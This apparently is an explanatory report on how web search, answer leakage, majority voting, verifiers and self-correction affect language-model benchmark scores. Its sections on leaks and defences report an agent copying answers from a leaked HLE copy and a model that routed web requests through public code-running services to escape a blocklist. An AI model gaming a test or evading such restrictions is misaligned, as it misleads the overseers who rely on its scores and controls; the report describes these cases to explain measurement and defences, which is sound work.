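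Search more than doubled the SimpleQA score of Sonar Deep Research, one of the three agents, and roughly tripled its HLE score. On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, search made almost no difference to any of the agents. Most SimpleQA questions need one fact, which a model can copy once it finds the right page. The agents could answer most of the GPQA questions they got right without searching.

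The other two agents scored 100% on the few SimpleQA questions for which they found a leaked copy and roughly 93% on the rest. Models without search do much worse on similar questions. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) corrected wrong answers in SimpleQA, removed repetitive questions and balanced the topics, leaving 1,000 questions. The best model it tested from memory alone, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.6 on F1, a measure that combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share correct among those attempted. The gap between 93 and 55.6 doesn't measure the gain from search, because the models, questions and measures all differ. But it does suggest that search was worth tens of points even to a leading model in 2025. That fits the 72.5 points that retrieval from a fixed collection added to a small Llama model's SimpleQA score.

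### Is the gain on Humanity's Last Exam shrinking?

HLE is the most useful test for following this gain over time, because developers often publish scores both with and without tools. The table is sorted by score without tools, and the last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 53.0% | 13.0 | 22% |
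| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (August version) | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.3% | 64.7% | 8.4 | 19% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | 10% |

The developers reported these scores themselves. R&D World compiled those for GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 from OpenAI's and Anthropic's publications, and LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* took DeepSeek's from the company's description of its model. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor to the model in the last row.

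Among the Claude models, the gain fell from 13.0 points in February 2026 to 4.1 in September. That 8.9-point fall is too large to be luck. Each score has a standard error of about 1 point, so the change in the gain would have a standard error of about 2 points even if all four scores were independent.

The trend among more recent models is much less certain, because retesting the same model can change its gain by a point or two. In July, Anthropic reported a gain of 8.4 points for Claude Opus 5, from 56.3% to 64.7%. In September, it reported a gain of 7.0 points for the same model, from 56.6% to 63.6%. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, but the reported gains were 5.5 points for Mythos 5 in June, 7.4 for Fable 5 in July and 6.0 in September. Comparing models within one document avoids some of this variation. In the September document, Fable 5.1 gained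 4.1 points, less than either Fable 5 or Opus 5, so the gain has probably kept shrinking, but the evidence is thin.

DeepSeek's model doesn't fit the pattern. It came out later than most of the Claude models in the table, yet it gained the most from tools. It scored 7.1 points lower than Claude Opus 4.8 without tools and 2.1 points higher with them. Small gains therefore go with high scores without tools, not just with recent release, and the size of the gain probably also depends on how well the developer has trained the model to use tools.

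The Claude models that score above 56% without tools all score close to one another with tools. Their scores range from 56.3% to 60.9% without tools and from 63.6% to 65.0% with them. One explanation is that the models that do best without tools know, or can work out, more of what the others have to look up.

Another is that HLE, like MMLU, has a ceiling below 100%. If the highest achievable score were 75% (a made-up figure), tools would have removed 37% of the avoidable errors for Opus 4.6, 45% for Opus 5 in July and 29% for Fable 5.1, so the steady decline would disappear. Testers have begun to replace HLE. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page now lists it as a legacy test, and the main index uses a set called HLE-Diamond.

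A third possibility is that recent models were trained on some of the questions. HLE has been public since early 2025, and Claude Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026. A model that has memorised an answer gets that question right with or without tools, so memorised answers would raise the score without tools more than the score with tools, making search look less useful than it is.

### What the scores leave open

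The scores with tools combine the effects of search and code, and the table gives no way to separate them. The Claude models had web search, a tool for opening pages, code execution, and a feature that lets the model call the other tools from inside a program. DeepSeek's description does not specify its tools.

Some indirect evidence suggests that search matters more than code. Perplexity's agents roughly isolate the effect of search, which tripled the HLE score of one of them. Code adds little to Claude Opus 5's score on research mathematics, and mathematics makes up 41% of HLE. But some HLE questions include images, and tools for cropping and measuring images greatly improved the same model's chart reading. Search probably accounts for most of the gain, but confirming this would require testing search alone and code alone.

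Token limits also differ. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's test of Mythos Preview, reports that the model had a limit of 3 million tokens per question and that the software condensed the text after every 50,000. Claude Opus 5 had a limit of 1 million tokens and no condensing. Both models scored 64.7% with tools, but the scores don't show whether Opus 5 would have scored higher with the larger limit.

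Scores also depend on who runs the test. Anthropic used an older Claude model to judge whether answers matched the key, and a different judge might accept or reject different answers. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests, recorded 53% for Fable 5, with the model refusing to answer 9% of the questions. Anthropic's figures for it without tools are 56.5% and 57.8%. That difference is about as large as the gain from tools for some models in the table, which is a good reason not to subtract one tester's score from another's.

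### Finding the answer key

A benchmark's questions and answers are usually online so that other researchers can use them, and a model with web search may find them. Han and colleagues call it search-time contamination when a search returns clues to an answer from material derived from the benchmark itself. It differs from ordinary contamination because the model can read the answer during the test, even if it never saw it in training.

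They looked for it on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models and datasets. A dataset's owner can restrict access to it, but anyone with access can upload an unrestricted copy, deliberately or by accident. In one case, Sonar Deep Research worked out a wrong answer to an HLE question, then found a copy of the benchmark that a third party had uploaded and gave the answer from the copy instead.

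Between mid-May and mid-June 2025, Han and colleagues recorded every source that the three Perplexity agents retrieved and counted how often one of them was a Hugging Face copy of the question:

| Benchmark | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 3.4% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| SimpleQA | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| GPQA | 2.3% | 1.9% | 4.2% |

The agents did better on the HLE questions for which they had found a copy than on the rest, by over 10 points for Sonar Pro and 20 for Sonar Deep Research. This comparison can mislead, though, because the questions that turn up in a search may be easier or harder than the others. On GPQA, for instance, finding a copy did not seem to help at all.

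Han and colleagues therefore blocked Hugging Face and gave the agents the same questions again. Accuracy fell by about 15 points. The second test also showed an effect on Sonar Deep Research's GPQA answers that had not shown up in the first comparison.

The effect on the whole benchmark is small because so few questions are involved:

3.4% of questions × 15 points = 0.5 points on HLE.

A leak worth half a point accounts for little of a gain that tripled one agent's score. But it could change the order of the four best scores with tools in the HLE table, which are within half a point of one another.

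Han and colleagues also tried to estimate what websites other than Hugging Face contributed. They restricted the search to pages dated before each benchmark's release, when no copy of the finished benchmark should have existed. HLE and SimpleQA scores fell below those with unrestricted search, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research on HLE, but stayed well above those without search. Much of the gain must therefore come from pages that could not have copied the benchmark.

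It is harder to judge how much of the remaining difference is leakage. The date restriction removes copies and discussions of the benchmark, but it also removes legitimate sources published later, such as a new paper that contains the answer, so the drop could overstate leakage. It could also understate leakage, because the restriction relies on the dates that websites supply and may have missed some pages that were undated or looked old.

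The 3% figure also depends on the agent. Han and colleagues tried search tools from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and found that the tools almost never returned a Hugging Face page. They suspected that several of the tools could not read the site's dataset previews. If so, a better page reader could have exposed those agents to the leak.

Older benchmarks have had longer to spread online. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) took nine questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and searched the web for each question's first 150 characters. For 25.3% of the 513 questions, the correct answer appeared in the excerpts of the top five results. An ordinary page about the subject may well contain the answer even if the question hasn't leaked. The study counted a question as contaminated only if the excerpts also contained more than 30% of its eight-word sequences, and 13.8%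 met both conditions. This is about four times the rate that Han and colleagues found on HLE, though the methods differ, and close to the 14.1% of MMLU questions that Fang and colleagues found in open training datasets.

The contamination rate was highest in science and mathematics, at 18.1%. The study estimates that removing the contaminated questions would lower models' scores in those subjects by about 5.4 points. This estimate is the product of the models' accuracy, the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4, so it is only as reliable as that factor. Nobody retested the models on clean questions to check it.

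### BrowseComp, where search is the whole task

Han and colleagues recommend testing search agents on benchmarks designed for searching. The best known is BrowseComp, whose answers are hard to find on the open web. Anthropic reports scores of 84.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, and lists 90.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A team of ten copies of an early version of Opus 5, working in parallel and messaging each other, scored 93.6%, 3.1 points above the best result for one copy. The team was also nearly six times as fast as a single copy with a 10-million-token limit, but it cost more.

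Leaks are a particular problem here because one page with the answer can replace the whole search the question is meant to require. An agent that reads millions of tokens also has more chances to find such a page. Anthropic's list of addresses blocked during the test suggests where leaks might be. It includes OpenAI's public collection of test code and a file store for it, several research papers, and a news article about the search abilities of an OpenAI product.

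Memory can also inflate BrowseComp scores. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) asks in its subtitle whether search agents are searching or only verifying what they already know. An agent that remembers a likely answer from training can confirm it by searching, which is much easier than finding it from the clues in the question. Its score would then partly measure memory, even if it opened only legitimate sources.

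### How developers block leaks, and what can get through

Anthropic describes three defences in its HLE test of Claude Opus 5.

The first is a list of more than 50 blocked addresses. The software removes the slashes from a page's address, lowercases it, and blocks the page if the result contains any entry on the list. For example, the entry "huggingface.co" blocks every page on that site. The list applies to search results as well as opened pages, so the model shouldn't see even an excerpt of a blocked page. Some entries cover whole websites, including homework-help services, while others cover single papers, two social media posts, a discussion thread and a page on the shopping site AliExpress.

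As a second defence, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, reviews every transcript and flags any that appear to have taken an answer from a source about HLE. The third defence is to count the answer as wrong if a flagged case is confirmed, even if the answer matches the key.

Blocking addresses stops only the pages that someone has already found, so a copy at a new address would get through until somebody added it to the list. New sources keep appearing, and the list includes papers from spring 2026, more than a year after HLE came out. For BrowseComp, Anthropic also blocks any page whose text contains the word "browsecomp". That catches many new pages about the benchmark, but not a page that reproduces a question without naming the benchmark.

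The reviewing model can miss cases too. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) lowered Claude Opus 4.6's HLE score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0% after an improved detection system flagged three more instances of cheating. Review is probably hardest when a model runs its searches from inside a program, because the program may read a whole page and pass on only a short extract. The transcript then might not show that the page was a copy of the benchmark.

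A capable model may also get around restrictions on its tools. In internal testing, Anthropic found that a model could write web addresses that made public online services run its code. The model could then make web requests from outside Anthropic's controlled environment, where a blocklist might not apply. For the HLE test of Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic therefore used a tool that opens only addresses already in the conversation, such as search results and links on pages the model has opened.

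Blocking whole websites and marking confirmed cases of leakage as wrong both make the gain from search look slightly smaller than it is. Blocking removes legitimate sources along with the leaks. When a confirmed case is marked wrong, the model loses credit for a question it might have answered correctly without the leaked page. None of the three defences addresses answers that a model memorised in training.

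Outsiders can check for leaks only if they can see what an agent did. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) therefore ran its main tests, on six sets of medical questions, with Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose queries, opened pages and reasoning are all visible. Han and colleagues published the complete records of their own experiments so that others could examine them. They also point out that such records can contain benchmark questions and answers, which agents could then find in future searches.

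## How much is gained by sampling many solutions and choosing one?

In 2022, a majority vote over dozens of solutions added almost 17 points to the largest Minerva model's score on MATH and about 18 points to PaLM's on GSM8K. A year later, a verifier that scored every step of a solution beat majority voting on MATH by 8.6 points. In 2025, verifiers tested on a stronger mathematics model beat it by only about half a point to three points. A vote adds no outside information, unlike a calculator or a search engine, so it can only help with questions the model already answers correctly some of the time.

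### Why voting works

A majority vote needs different solutions to the same question. To get them, the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, instead of always taking the most likely one.

Take a question with two possible answers and three independent samples. If the model is right 60% of the time, the vote is right when all three samples are right or exactly two are:

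0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 64.8%

If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same sum gives 0.064 + 0.288 = 35.2%. Voting makes the more common answer even more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is correct.

Most mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers, which helps the vote. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, as before, but spreads its mistakes evenly over six wrong answers. The right answer is now four times as common as any rival. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) gives a lower limit on the chance that a vote over N samples picks the right answer:

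1 − Σ e<sup>−N(√p₁ − √pₖ)²</sup>

Here p₁ is the probability of the right answer, pₖ is the probability of one wrong answer, and the sum runs over all the wrong ones. With 40 samples, each of the six terms is about 0.018, so the vote is right at least 89% of the time. If half of the model's mistakes led to the same wrong answer, that answer would have a probability of 30%, and it would take about 320 samples for the formula to guarantee similar accuracy.

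Correct solutions agree because different lines of reasoning lead to the same answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that asks how far Henry cycled between two stops on a 60-mile trip. He made the first stop after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. When PaLM always chose the most likely token, it subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. In one random sample it subtracted both distances from 60, and in another it placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both samples reached the correct answer, 25 miles.

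### How much the vote added

Wang and colleagues named the method self-consistency and tested it with 40 samples per question. Google used it for Minerva a few months later, with 256 samples for the two smaller models and 64 for the largest. The last two columns are calculated from the scores.

| Model | Test | One solution | Majority vote | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
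| UL2 (20 billion parameters) | GSM8K | 4.1% | 7.3% | 3.2 | 3% |
| LaMDA (137 billion) | GSM8K | 17.1% | 27.7% | 10.6 | 13% |
| PaLM (540 billion) | GSM8K | 56.5% | 74.4% | 17.9 | 41% |
| Codex | GSM8K | 60.1% | 78.0% | 17.9 | 45% |
| Minerva (8 billion) | MATH | 14.1% | 25.4% | 11.3 | 13% |
| Minerva (62 billion) | MATH | 27.6% | 43.4% | 15.8 | 22% |
| Minerva (540 billion) | MATH | 33.6% | 50.3% | 16.7 | 25% |

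PaLM gained about ten times as much from voting as from a calculator. Stronger models gained more, probably because the right answer was more often their most common one. But the gain shrinks once a model makes few mistakes. On a set of easy science questions where PaLM scored 95.3% without voting, voting added 1.1 points.

Voting helps more when the solutions come from sampling varied reasoning than when they come from varying the prompt. Wang and colleagues had LaMDA answer each GSM8K question with 40 different orderings of the examples in the prompt, always taking the most likely token. A vote over those answers scored 19.2%, compared with 27.7% for a vote over 40 random samples. In a test with PaLM, giving more weight to the solutions with higher probability under the model made almost no difference (74.1%, against 74.4% for an unweighted vote). PaLM gave its right and wrong solutions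 similar probabilities, so these were a poor guide to which solution to pick. Agreement between solutions was a better guide, because the winning answer was correct more often when a larger share of the samples gave it.

Most of the gain comes from the first few dozen samples. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that Minerva reached 97% of its final voted accuracy with 64 samples on MATH and 16 on GSM8K. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) explains with a proof why the gains level off. As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the model's most likely answer, so the voted score approaches the share of questions for which that answer is correct.

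For the same reason, voting doesn't correct a mistake that most of the samples share. If a model usually multiplies 4 by 6 to work out how many 6-inch pieces Tracy can cut from a 4-foot wire, the vote will still choose the wrong answer, 24, after a thousand samples.

### Right answers that lose the vote

Coverage is the share of questions for which at least one sample is correct. If a model has a probability p of solving a question, the chance that at least one of k samples solves it is

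1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

A model with a 1% chance of solving a question on each attempt has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and is almost certain to do so in 1,000. Voting would still almost never select the correct answer, because some wrong answer would be more common.

Steinhardt's 25-point ceiling for better selection came from this kind of gap. For the 62-billion-parameter Minerva, at least one of 256 samples had the right final answer for 84.5% of MATH problems. Lewkowycz and colleagues read solutions to problems where only one sample had the right answer and the vote had failed, and estimated that about 30% of them reached the answer through faulty reasoning. After allowing for this, coverage was at least 68%, the figure Steinhardt used, compared with 43.4% for the vote.

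Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, took this much further, with up to 10,000 samples per problem. On 128 MATH problems, the share for which Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 produced at least one correct solution rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000, which is all but two of the problems. They also tried choosing one solution per problem by majority vote or with verifiers. Over the same range, the method that improved most raised the share of problems answered correctly from 40.50% to 41.41%, or about one more problem.

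Across most of the models and tests, coverage c grew with the number of samples k roughly as

c ≈ e<sup>ak<sup>b</sup></sup>,

where a and b are negative numbers fitted to each case. Over a wide range, this means that every tenfold increase in samples adds a similar number of points. The fit was noticeably worse for some models, especially on formal proofs.

High coverage on mathematics tests can overstate a model's reasoning ability. Pythia-160M, a tiny model by current standards, solved 0.27% of MATH problems in one attempt and 57% at least once in 10,000 attempts. Many MATH answers are small whole numbers, so thousands of guesses are likely to hit many of them without sound reasoning. Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that, even with one attempt per problem, 30% of the 62-billion-parameter Minerva's correct answers at the hardest level rested on faulty reasoning.

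Luck matters much less when a program can check the whole solution. A proof checker such as Lean can verify every step of a formal proof, so one valid proof among 10,000 attempts is enough, and nobody needs to know the answer in advance. Software can also come with tests. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bugs and feature requests from software projects, Brown and colleagues raised the share that DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best published system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. That comparison favors repeated sampling, though, because the successful attempts were picked out using the benchmark's own scoring tests, while a programmer with a new bug would have to write good tests first.

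### Verifiers trained on final answers

Word problems have no such checker, so researchers train a model to do the job. An answer-level verifier learns from whole solutions, each with a label for whether its final answer is right. Cobbe and colleagues built theirs for GSM8K in three stages:

1. Fine-tune a model on the training problems, but only briefly, because longer training makes its solutions too similar to one another.
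2. Have it write 100 solutions to each training problem, and label each solution by comparing its final answer with the key.
3. Train a second model on these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct.

For each test problem, the first model writes 100 solutions and the verifier picks the one it rates highest. This verifier produced the 20-point gain that Steinhardt cited for GPT-3. Wang and colleagues list the scores as 35% without the verifier and 55% with it.

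With labels based on final answers, a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning still counts as a good example. The verifier may also fail to learn how to check solutions thoroughly. Cobbe and colleagues found that a large model with a small verifier did much better than a small model with a large verifier. They suggest that the verifier often relied on rough clues about which solutions look right.

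### Verifiers trained on each step

A step-level verifier, also called a process reward model, estimates whether each line of a solution is correct. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI ran the best-known comparison of step-level and answer-level verifiers. They collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in solutions to MATH problems. Labellers stopped at the first mistake in each solution, so their labels showed where the reasoning went wrong, while an answer-level label shows only that there is a mistake somewhere.

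The verifier's score for a solution was the product of its scores for the steps, so one doubtful step was enough to give the whole solution a low score. If each of ten steps has a 98% chance of being right, the solution scores 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or 82%. If one of those steps drops to 20%, the solution scores 17%.

The researchers had a model write 1,860 solutions to each problem in a representative sample of MATH's test set, and compared three ways of choosing among them:

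| Method | Score on the MATH sample | Score on 234 newer exam questions (100 solutions each) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.6% | 61.3% |
| Answer-level verifier | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Step-level verifier | 78.2% | 72.9% |

The step-level verifier made 28% fewer errors than the vote on MATH, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. Its score of 78.2% was above Steinhardt's median forecast of 73%, although the result did not count towards the forecast. The two verifiers had learned from different sets of solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller experiment in which only the type of label differed. The verifier trained on step labels did better in that experiment too. Davidson and colleagues estimated that switching to step labels gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 8 on one mathematics benchmark.

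The newer questions came from exams published after the model's main training data was collected. The verifiers helped most on the American competition problems, where the vote scored only 32.8%, so the model's most common answer was usually wrong. The answer-level verifier scored 49.1% and the step-level one 53.2%, because both could choose an answer that few of the samples had reached. On the calculus, chemistry and physics exams, the vote scored between 71.7% and 82.2%, and the answer-level verifier did worse than the vote.

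Human labels for every step are expensive, so later work has mostly replaced them with automatic ones. In one common method, a model completes the solution many times from a given step, and the share of attempts that reach the right answer becomes that step's label. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) used automatic labels to train a verifier whose scores weighted a majority vote. Together, the verifier and the vote raised Gemini Pro's score from 51% to 69.4% on MATH-500 and from 86.4% to 93.6% on GSM8K, though an ordinary majority vote would have produced part of each gain.

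*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a verifier without step labels. The verifier writes out its reasoning before judging a solution, and training rewards it only when its verdict on the outcome is correct. Assessing the steps accurately tends to produce better verdicts, so the training also improves step-by-step checking.

### Smaller gains over the vote since 2025

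Two studies tested verifiers on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small mathematics model from Alibaba that is much better at MATH than the models of 2022. The first three rows below come from *SCAN* (2025), and the last two from *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). Each method chose among eight solutions. The averages in the last two rows are calculated from the four scores.

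| Method | GSM8K | MATH | College Math | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 96.9% | 87.3% | 47.4% | 43.0% | 68.7% |
| Step-level verifier, human labels | 97.0% | 87.6% | 47.7% | 45.0% | 69.3% |
| Step-level verifier, automatic labels | 97.1% | 86.9% | 47.8% | 44.4% | 69.1% |
| Step-level verifier, 72 billion parameters | 97.6% | 88.7% | 49.3% | 48.1% | 70.9% |
| Answer-level verifier, 72 billion parameters | 97.9% | 88.5% | 49.6% | 49.9% | 71.5% |

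The 7-billion-parameter verifier with human labels beat the vote by 0.3 points on MATH, compared with 8.6 points in OpenAI's experiment. Much of the difference must come from the setup, because eight solutions are less likely than 1,860 to include a rare correct answer, and a model that already scores 87.3% leaves fewer errors to correct. The gains were larger on OlympiadBench, the hardest of the four tests, where the best verifier beat the vote by 6.9 points. However, that verifier had about ten times as many parameters as the model whose solutions it judged, and the two studies may not have used the same eight solutions.

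Step labels also lost their clear advantage in these results. At 72 billion parameters, the answer-level verifier scored slightly higher than the step-level one on these four tests and slightly lower on an average of seven. The two kinds of label may work best together. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a verifier trained on step labels averaged 72.1% across six models, with 8 to 128 solutions per problem. Adding final-answer labels raised that to 73.4%, and a new training method that used both reached 74.4%.

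Combining votes with verifiers can help because they tend to fail in different ways. A verifier may give one bad solution a very high score, but that solution will lose a plain vote if no other solution reaches the same answer. A weighted vote adds up the verifier's scores for all the solutions that share an answer and picks the answer with the highest total. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) reports that two of its verifiers did worse than a plain vote when they picked the top solution, but better than a plain vote when their scores weighted the vote.

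Another approach accepts the vote's answer when most of the samples agree and uses the verifier only when they don't. *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025) tested this and a weighted variant with 128 solutions per problem from OpenAI's GPT-4o. On MATH, both methods beat the vote alone and the verifier alone. On a set of altered GSM8K problems, neither improved on two of the three verifiers, because the vote was much weaker than those verifiers. OpenAI's researchers similarly found in 2023 that adding a vote to their strong step-level verifier made no noticeable difference.

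### When more samples make the choice worse

As the number of samples grows, accuracy levels off with voting but can fall when a verifier chooses the solution. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy with their 6-billion-parameter verifier improved up to 400 solutions per problem and then fell. A larger set is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores above the correct ones, and the highest-scoring solution is the one selected.

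Suppose one solution in 1,000 is wrong but scores higher than any correct one. If even one of these is sampled, choosing the highest-scoring solution selects a wrong one, however many of the others are correct. With 100 solutions, the chance of sampling at least one is 1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 10%. It rises to 33% with 400 solutions and 96% with 3,200.

Cobbe and colleagues reduced the problem by taking a vote among the top-ranked solutions. Voting worked best among the top three to five of 100 solutions, and among about the top 30 of 3,200. Better verifiers also help, but even recent ones make many mistakes. On solutions to Omni-MATH, a set of very hard competition problems, the 72-billion-parameter step-level verifier correctly judged 64.8% of the flawed solutions and 78.8% of the correct ones.

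Every extra solution also costs money, but many attempts can still be a bargain if the model is cheap enough. Brown and colleagues compared the cost of running three models on SWE-bench Lite, at 2024 prices:

| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 5 | 29.62% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.00% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.70% | $51 |

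The cheap model won because each of its attempts cost about a twentieth as much as the others' and because the benchmark's own tests were used to choose among its attempts. The best use of a fixed amount of computation depended on the task. On MATH, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with many samples always had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter version with fewer, but on competitive programming problems the larger model was almost always better.

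### Many short attempts or one long one?

Reasoning models offer another way to spend the same tokens: a single, longer chain of thought. Eight separate solutions of 4,000 tokens and one solution of 32,000 contain the same amount of text, but the long one takes more computation, because the model refers back to everything it has written so far. Brown and colleagues approximate the number of operations per token as

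2 × (parameters + 2 × layers × width × tokens so far),

where the width is the length of the vector that represents each token inside the model. The smallest Minerva has 8.63 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096. For a model of that shape, the single long solution would take about 40% more computation than the eight short ones. The short ones can also run at the same time, so the user waits less.

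In a long chain, the model can build on an early result, or notice a mistake and revise its solution, which can make a different answer the most likely one. Voting doesn't allow this, because the model makes each attempt without seeing the others, and the vote can only return an answer that at least one attempt reached. The advantage of a long chain matters most on questions where voting fails because most short attempts go wrong in the same way.

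Splitting a token budget across many attempts can also leave each one too short to finish. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, hit its token limit in all eight attempts at one of Arabzadeh and colleagues' problems, so there were no finished answers to vote on. A single attempt with eight times the limit might have solved the problem using the same number of tokens, but nobody reported trying it.

The 2026 results for Claude Opus 5 don't show whether many short attempts work better than one long one. Its olympiad proofs were all correct, so selection could not improve the score, and the ten copies that beat a single run on BrowseComp exchanged messages, so they were not independent samples. The 2025 tests with eight solutions don't show this either, because the Qwen model they used doesn't write the long chains of thought that reasoning models do. A fair test would compare both methods using one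 reasoning model, the same total computation and the same questions.

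## Can a model find and correct its own reasoning errors?

Revising within a long chain of thought helps little unless the model can find and fix its mistakes. Models in 2023 were bad at this. When researchers asked GPT-4 to review its answers to school word problems without help, its score fell from 95.5% to 91.5%. Newer training methods have made models much less likely to change right answers to wrong ones. In eight reasoning models from 2025, checking after the first answer added 1.4 to 3.5 points on mathematics tests. Reasoning training seems to have raised scores mainly by making the first answer right more often.

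### Noticing, locating and repairing

To correct its own reasoning, a model must notice that something is wrong, find the mistake, and fix it. A model that answers that Tracy's 4-foot wire can be cut into 24 six-inch pieces could notice the error by calculating that 24 such pieces would need 12 feet of wire. It would then have to trace the error to the missing conversion from feet to inches and redo the calculation.

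Outside feedback can help a model detect and locate its errors. A failed software test shows that a program is wrong, and the error message may even identify the faulty line. Running code to check an answer can help in the same way. In intrinsic self-correction, the model gets only its earlier answer and an instruction to review it, so it has to detect, locate and correct any error without outside help.

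*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured each stage of self-correction separately in three older models, using their own wrong solutions to some of the harder GSM8K problems. The last column shows the results when the model first guessed which step was wrong and then received that guess as a hint.

| Model | Wrong solutions | Noticed | Repaired without a hint | Repaired with its own hint |
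|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |

Claude repaired almost three times as many errors as it noticed. Li suggests that it sometimes solved the problem correctly from scratch without recognising the mistake. GPT-3.5 noticed 81.5% of its errors but repaired few of them. That figure may overstate its ability to detect errors, because the test contained only wrong solutions, and a model that called everything wrong would have scored 100%.

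DeepSeek-Chat made the fewest errors but repaired the smallest share of them without a hint. Li's explanation is that a stronger model's remaining errors are "deeper", meaning that it has misread the problem or reasoned badly, whereas a weaker model has often just miscalculated. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. DeepSeek-Chat repaired 5 of 30 solutions, which is compatible with a true rate from 6% to 35%. Li also writes that the hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek-Chat's repairs rose from 5 to 8 with them.

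### Why a second look can lower the score

Suppose a model gets 75% of questions right at first. On a second look it repairs 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 8% of its right ones. By the repair-and-spoil equation, the change is

(25 × 0.20) − (75 × 0.08) = 5 − 6 = −1 point.

The score falls from 75% to 74%, even though the model is two and a half times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to make a right one wrong. To keep its score from falling, it would have to be three times as likely, because it starts with three right answers for every wrong one. A model that starts at 95% would have to be 19 times as likely, because it has 19 right answers for every wrong one.

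Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, reports that Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a small reasoning model from Microsoft, first solved 1,220 of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. On a second pass, it corrected 27 of its 99 wrong answers (27%) but changed 31 of its right answers (2.5%) to wrong ones, for a net loss of four. A tight token limit had cut short about half of its first chains of thought, so the result might differ with a higher limit.

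### The first claims and the reply

Two methods from March 2023 made self-correction popular. *Self-Refine* uses one model, without extra training, to write an answer, comment on it and revise it, repeating the last two steps until a stopping condition is met. Its examples include making a chatbot's reply more engaging and a program more efficient. In *Reflexion*, the model turns feedback on a failed attempt into a short written summary, which it reads before trying again. *Reflexion* reports improvements of 22 points on AlfWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, 20% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and up to 11% on the programming problems in HumanEval.

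Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found a flaw in some of these results. In the reasoning tests, the software had compared each answer with the answer key and ended the process as soon as the model was right. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiments with the key and then without it, so that the model itself had to decide whether to keep its answer:

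| Model and test | First answer | Key decides when to stop | One review, no key | Two reviews, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

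Every score rose with the answer key, but without it none rose and most fell. Some of the falls are small, and GPT-4 answered only 100 or 200 questions per test, so its 4-point loss on GSM8K amounts to eight questions. The direction is consistent, however, and Llama 2 fell much further, from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K after two reviews.

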